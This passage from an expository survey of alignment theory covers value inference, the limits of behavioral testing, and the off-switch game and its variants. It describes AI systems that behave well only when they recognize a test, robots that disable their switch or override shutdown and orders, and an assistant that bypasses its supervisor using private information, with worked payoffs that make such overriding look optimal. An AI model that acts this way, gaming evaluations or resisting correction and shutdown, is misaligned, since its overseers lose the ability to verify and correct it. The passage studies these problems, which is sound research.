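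### Reasons, norms and roles instead of preferences

Another reply is that preferences are the wrong thing to look for, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. According to Smart and colleagues' summary, the paper rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

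In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences record what people choose but not why. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by setting aside choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting for missing information. But preferences don't determine which conditions disqualify a choice, or how much information is enough. Interviewers also need a theory of value, to choose among endless possible questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, they must already understand that a choice between honesty and kindness would be revealing.

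Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. These models would separate love, responsibility and community from tastes, fads and addictions, and would record how values support one another. For example, a model might record that the dieter cares about health in order to be there for the children, and an assistant could then apply this reason to situations the dieter never mentioned. Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical.

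Changing the target from preferences to values does not by itself escape the theorem, because any set of values can fit any behavior, just as any reward function can. Restricting what counts as a value does help, but the restriction is another normative assumption. Somebody has to decide whether the cake is an addiction or one of the pleasures of a good life. Unlike a hidden assumption about preferences, this one is visible, so people can argue about it.

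Norms and roles may be easier to identify than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. Norms are more public than wants because people state them, teach them to children and complain when somebody breaks them, and many professions write their duties down. For example, a person can learn that some medicines require a prescription without knowing what any pharmacist wants.

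Even so, behavior alone doesn't always reveal a norm. If everyone in an office eats at noon, there may be a rule, or they may all be hungry. Seeing how they treat a colleague who eats at eleven would help, provided the observer can recognize disapproval. Identifying a norm also doesn't show that an AI should follow it. Whole societies once accepted slavery, and Edelman and colleagues want models that can represent its rejection as moral progress rather than an arbitrary change. Knowing an AI's role can also leave the original question unanswered. A household assistant's role is presumably to help the people it works for, so it still has to know whether the dieter is better off with cake in the house.

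*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses a proposal similar to negotiation, which is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but points out that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The AI systems themselves may also shift the norms, for instance if people who use them every day become more willing to let them act on their own. Still, defining a fair process may be easier than the original problem, since societies have long experience of arguing about fair procedures.

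### Finding out what an AI system aims at

Developers have a similar problem with AI systems, because they also judge a model's aims largely by its behavior. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests can't identify these aims under three assumptions:

- The tester sees the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- Models can respond to clues that they are being tested.
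- Two models with different aims behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere.

In the proof, the probability of any test transcript depends on what the tester does, which clues appear and how the model responds to them. All of these are the same for both models, so any given transcript is as likely from one as from the other. Therefore, no way of scoring the transcripts can tell the models apart better than chance.

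The conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption, and would hold even if neither model could recognize a test. But recognition makes that assumption believable, since without it two models with different aims would agree in every test only by coincidence. A model that recognizes tests can behave well in them on purpose, so more tests of the same kind won't help.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails, but in real use it has them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another depends on the guardrails and fails without them. A third uses them as a sign that it is being tested, and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. All three cross safely in the tests, so the tests can't distinguish a sound agent from a fragile one or from one that is hiding its aim.

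Testing an AI system is difficult because the dangerous situations may never come up in a test. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has a different difficulty, since it knows everything a person would do and still can't tell what the person wants. A tester who knew that much about an AI system could see directly whether it would ever misbehave, and would have less need to know its aims.

Making tests more realistic helps to some extent. Let I be the amount of information that a model's observations give it about whether it is in a test or in real use. If both are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

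√(2I).

If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, the model must behave the same in both. But this bound limits only average behavior. If one real interaction in 10,000 offers an opportunity that never appears in tests, I is tiny, but the model could still misuse every such opportunity.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply whenever a prompt made clear that it was an evaluation, to show that ordinary training can produce a model that treats tests differently. The model complied perfectly when the signal was explicit but less reliably when it was only implied. Because Santos-Grueiro trained this behavior deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such models arise by accident. Großmann cites a more worrying result by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models trained on texts about how evaluations work refused harmful requests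 more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying a model's aims would require evidence from inside the model. Developers are better placed to get this than anyone studying a person, because they have the model's entire program and can run it as often as they like. But in Armstrong's terms, they have white-box access without the labels, so they would still have to show that some internal pattern represents an aim rather than a rule of thumb that happens to work in tests. Santos-Grueiro describes this as an open problem.

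## The off-switch game

The agents in the shutdown theorems already have settled preferences. An agent that is still unsure what people want may have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the person holding the switch knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this idea in a model with one person and one robot. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, and it can do one of three things:

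- *Act* at once, disabling the switch if necessary. The person gets U.
- *Switch itself off*. The person gets 0.
- *Wait*. The robot describes its plan, and the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot's only aim is to get the person as much utility as possible, but it doesn't know U. The game is a simple case of a *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* game, also called an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes these as games in which a person and a robot work toward a goal that only the person knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, but in an assistance game they can also choose their actions to teach the robot.

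A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting, whatever U turns out to be. The same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the plan if it is bad.

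The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off when the plan was good as when it was bad, waiting would be no better than the best alternative. This also explains why Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply. In that theorem, the agent's action changes only the chance of a press, but here waiting also raises the expected value of U if nobody presses the switch, since the person will have stopped the bad plans. The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its switch, whereas utility indifference can at best make an agent not care about it. Thorstad lists the game among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown is not so difficult.

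### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The value of waiting falls to

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot overrides the person once e exceeds 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Overrides if e is above |
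|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.001 |

When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot waits only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

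They also consider a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, as in Boltzmann rationality. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because the person is more likely to allow better plans. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the gain disappears, but the loss remains as long as the person sometimes errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that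 the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain, but a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a plan worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Nayebi's assistant avoids this tradeoff by ranking deference above its task, so it waits for approval however confident it is.

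The robot also has to estimate e, which ties the shutdown problem to the problem of inferring preferences. Suppose the robot has proposed 100 similar plans and its owner has stopped 40 of them. Perhaps those 40 plans were bad and the owner was right every time, in which case the robot should keep asking. Or perhaps all 100 were good and the owner was wrong 40 times, in which case it should stop asking. Both explanations fit the record, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, observing more of the owner's behavior may not show which is correct. The robot's estimate of e, and therefore its willingness to accept shutdown, depends on what its designers assumed about human error.

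A wrong assumption can make a robot impossible to correct even if the person makes no mistakes. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes, A or B. To build A, the person must put the next block at the side. To build B, they can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person ignores it and picks at random among equally good moves, so it expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is A and ½ if the goal is B. If it starts out 70 percent sure of B and sees a block at the side, its probability for A rises only to

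0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

The robot therefore finishes B. A block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B, so a person who wants A has no way to get it. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each move as a deliberate signal. The robot infers that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have put it on top to make this clear. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. But this relies on a different assumption about people, so someone who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will end up with A.

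### A robot that has finished learning

Critics object that deference based on uncertainty is temporary. Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new when someone presses the switch, so it has no reason to defer. It then acts like an agent with a fixed goal, and if that goal is wrong, the original shutdown problem returns.

The problem can start much earlier, because the robot can foresee that it will learn. In the earlier example, the plan is good with probability 0.6, and if the person errs 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5.5. If the robot could disable its switch, study the person's letters and past choices, and then judge the plan with an error rate of only 1 percent, it would expect 5.9. So it would disable the switch while it was still very uncertain about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game,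 in which the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

The robot waits because the person's decision is evidence about U. If people's behavior provided no evidence about U, the robot would have no reason to wait for them, so giving it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve wouldn't help.

The usual reply is that a robot that has learned what people want would be right to act. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make this argument precise in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's preferences and then decides whether to obey. They prove that the best possible robot does at least as well for the person, on average, as one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. In simulations, the robot obeyed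 less and less as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. It learned more slowly from people who made more mistakes, but eventually helped them more.

So disobedience isn't always a fault. A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The reply is sound, but it assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. People want an off switch largely in case something goes wrong, and the robot's model may be what goes wrong.

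### Errors in the robot's model

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's model of a person's preferences is wrong. If the model left out some of the things the person cared about, orders that served those things looked like mistakes to the robot. It then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model instead included things the person didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still eventually learned the right preferences. They therefore recommend models that include too much rather than too little.

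They also propose a way to check whether a robot's model leaves out some of the person's purposes, for robots that adopt whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should nearly always agree with an order when it considers that order alone, since some set of preferences usually makes the order the best one. The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and considers each order separately. If it often can't find preferences that would justify the order, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when purposes were missing, and no worse when none were.

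*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose a programming mistake makes the robot treat two different actions as the same. The person always orders the better action, and the robot predicts these orders perfectly, so it passes the check. Once it acts on its own, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

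In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. The risky plan is slightly better in half of all cases and disastrous in the other half, and only the person knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a single error, a plus sign where there should be a minus.

| Option | True value | Value to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risky plan, harmless case | 2 | 2 |
| Risky plan, disastrous case | −50 | 54 |
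| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot is still uncertain which case it is in and learns from what the person says. But it rates the risky plan best in both cases, so no order can change its choice. Disaster follows in 5 percent of games and lowers the person's utility by 2.5 on average, more than the person can gain in all the others. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's utility are correct.

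The person does much better if engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can then order the safe plan, shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one, and get 0.9 on average. But if there is a route to its goal where nobody can order it to shut down, the faulty robot takes that route.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the whole system being free of errors. It should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and the robot should have no incentive to remove or bypass it, even if the robot's reward function or initial beliefs are wrong. This is more realistic than requiring a perfect model of human preferences. But building an agent with no incentive to bypass its shutdown mechanism is the original shutdown problem, and in this case uncertainty about what people want doesn't reliably solve it. Milli and colleagues want robots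 to judge orders for themselves eventually, but to err on the side of obedience until the robots' models are better.

### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a robot can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person with exactly the same goals.

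In their example, an AI assistant has code that would delete files for its user. The code works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. The user knows which version the computer has, while the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
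|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On the old system, running it is worth −1 on average, so the user says no and gets 0. On the new system, running it is worth 2, so the user says yes. The average payoff over both systems is 1.

The assistant can do better by running old-version code without asking and waiting for approval only when the code is for the new version. Old-version code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and new-version code is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, because only users with the new system approve it. The overall average is 1.75, the best the assistant and user can achieve. Always waiting is worse because users with the old system would reject code that works for them.

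Always waiting is among the best strategies if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to wait if it knows everything the user knows. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the user more information makes the assistant wait less rather than more. Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it wait less. Always waiting is again guaranteed to be among the best strategies only if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen.

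Measured by the payoffs in the table, the assistant's behavior in this example is good for the user. Garber and colleagues point out that such payoffs may not capture everything people care about. If they don't, an assistant that bypasses its user to maximize the payoffs could do harm.

Private information can also lead to an outcome that is bad by the game's own payoffs. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that the bracket is failing. The robot can only go ahead or ask its supervisor, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. Going ahead yields 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The supervisor can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a problem, so expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve.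 The robot knows that the plan is harmful but also that the supervisor would approve it, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack falls. If the supervisor treated the question itself as a warning, the robot would ask and the supervisor would stop it.

### Whether waiting is always worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this theorem has substantial assumptions, including that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something, because even good evidence occasionally misleads. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way.

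Another assumption is that the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in complicated cases, and any physical machine can malfunction. According to Neth, an agent that thinks there is even a small chance that it will update incorrectly will in some situations maximize expected utility by refusing free information.

Even if both assumptions hold, the robot may misunderstand the person's answer. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob is 90 percent sure that she wants it. If she does, the booking is worth 45 on average, and if she doesn't, it is worth −5. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and doing as she says is worth

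0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob does better by not asking Alice once ε is above about 1.2 percent. The threshold is low because an unwanted booking does Alice little harm, while a mistaken refusal loses her a lot. Her answer could mislead Rob because of a bad connection, or because she isn't honest with herself about what she wants.

The example also shows that wanting information is different from deferring. If ε is 2 percent, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer as long as it can still do what it thinks best, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

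Neth argues that even a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences too often for anyone to assume that such failures will be rare. Given what it believes, Rob is right to book the hotel if its initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, and Neth argues that specifying the right initial beliefs about people's preferences is presumably just as hard.
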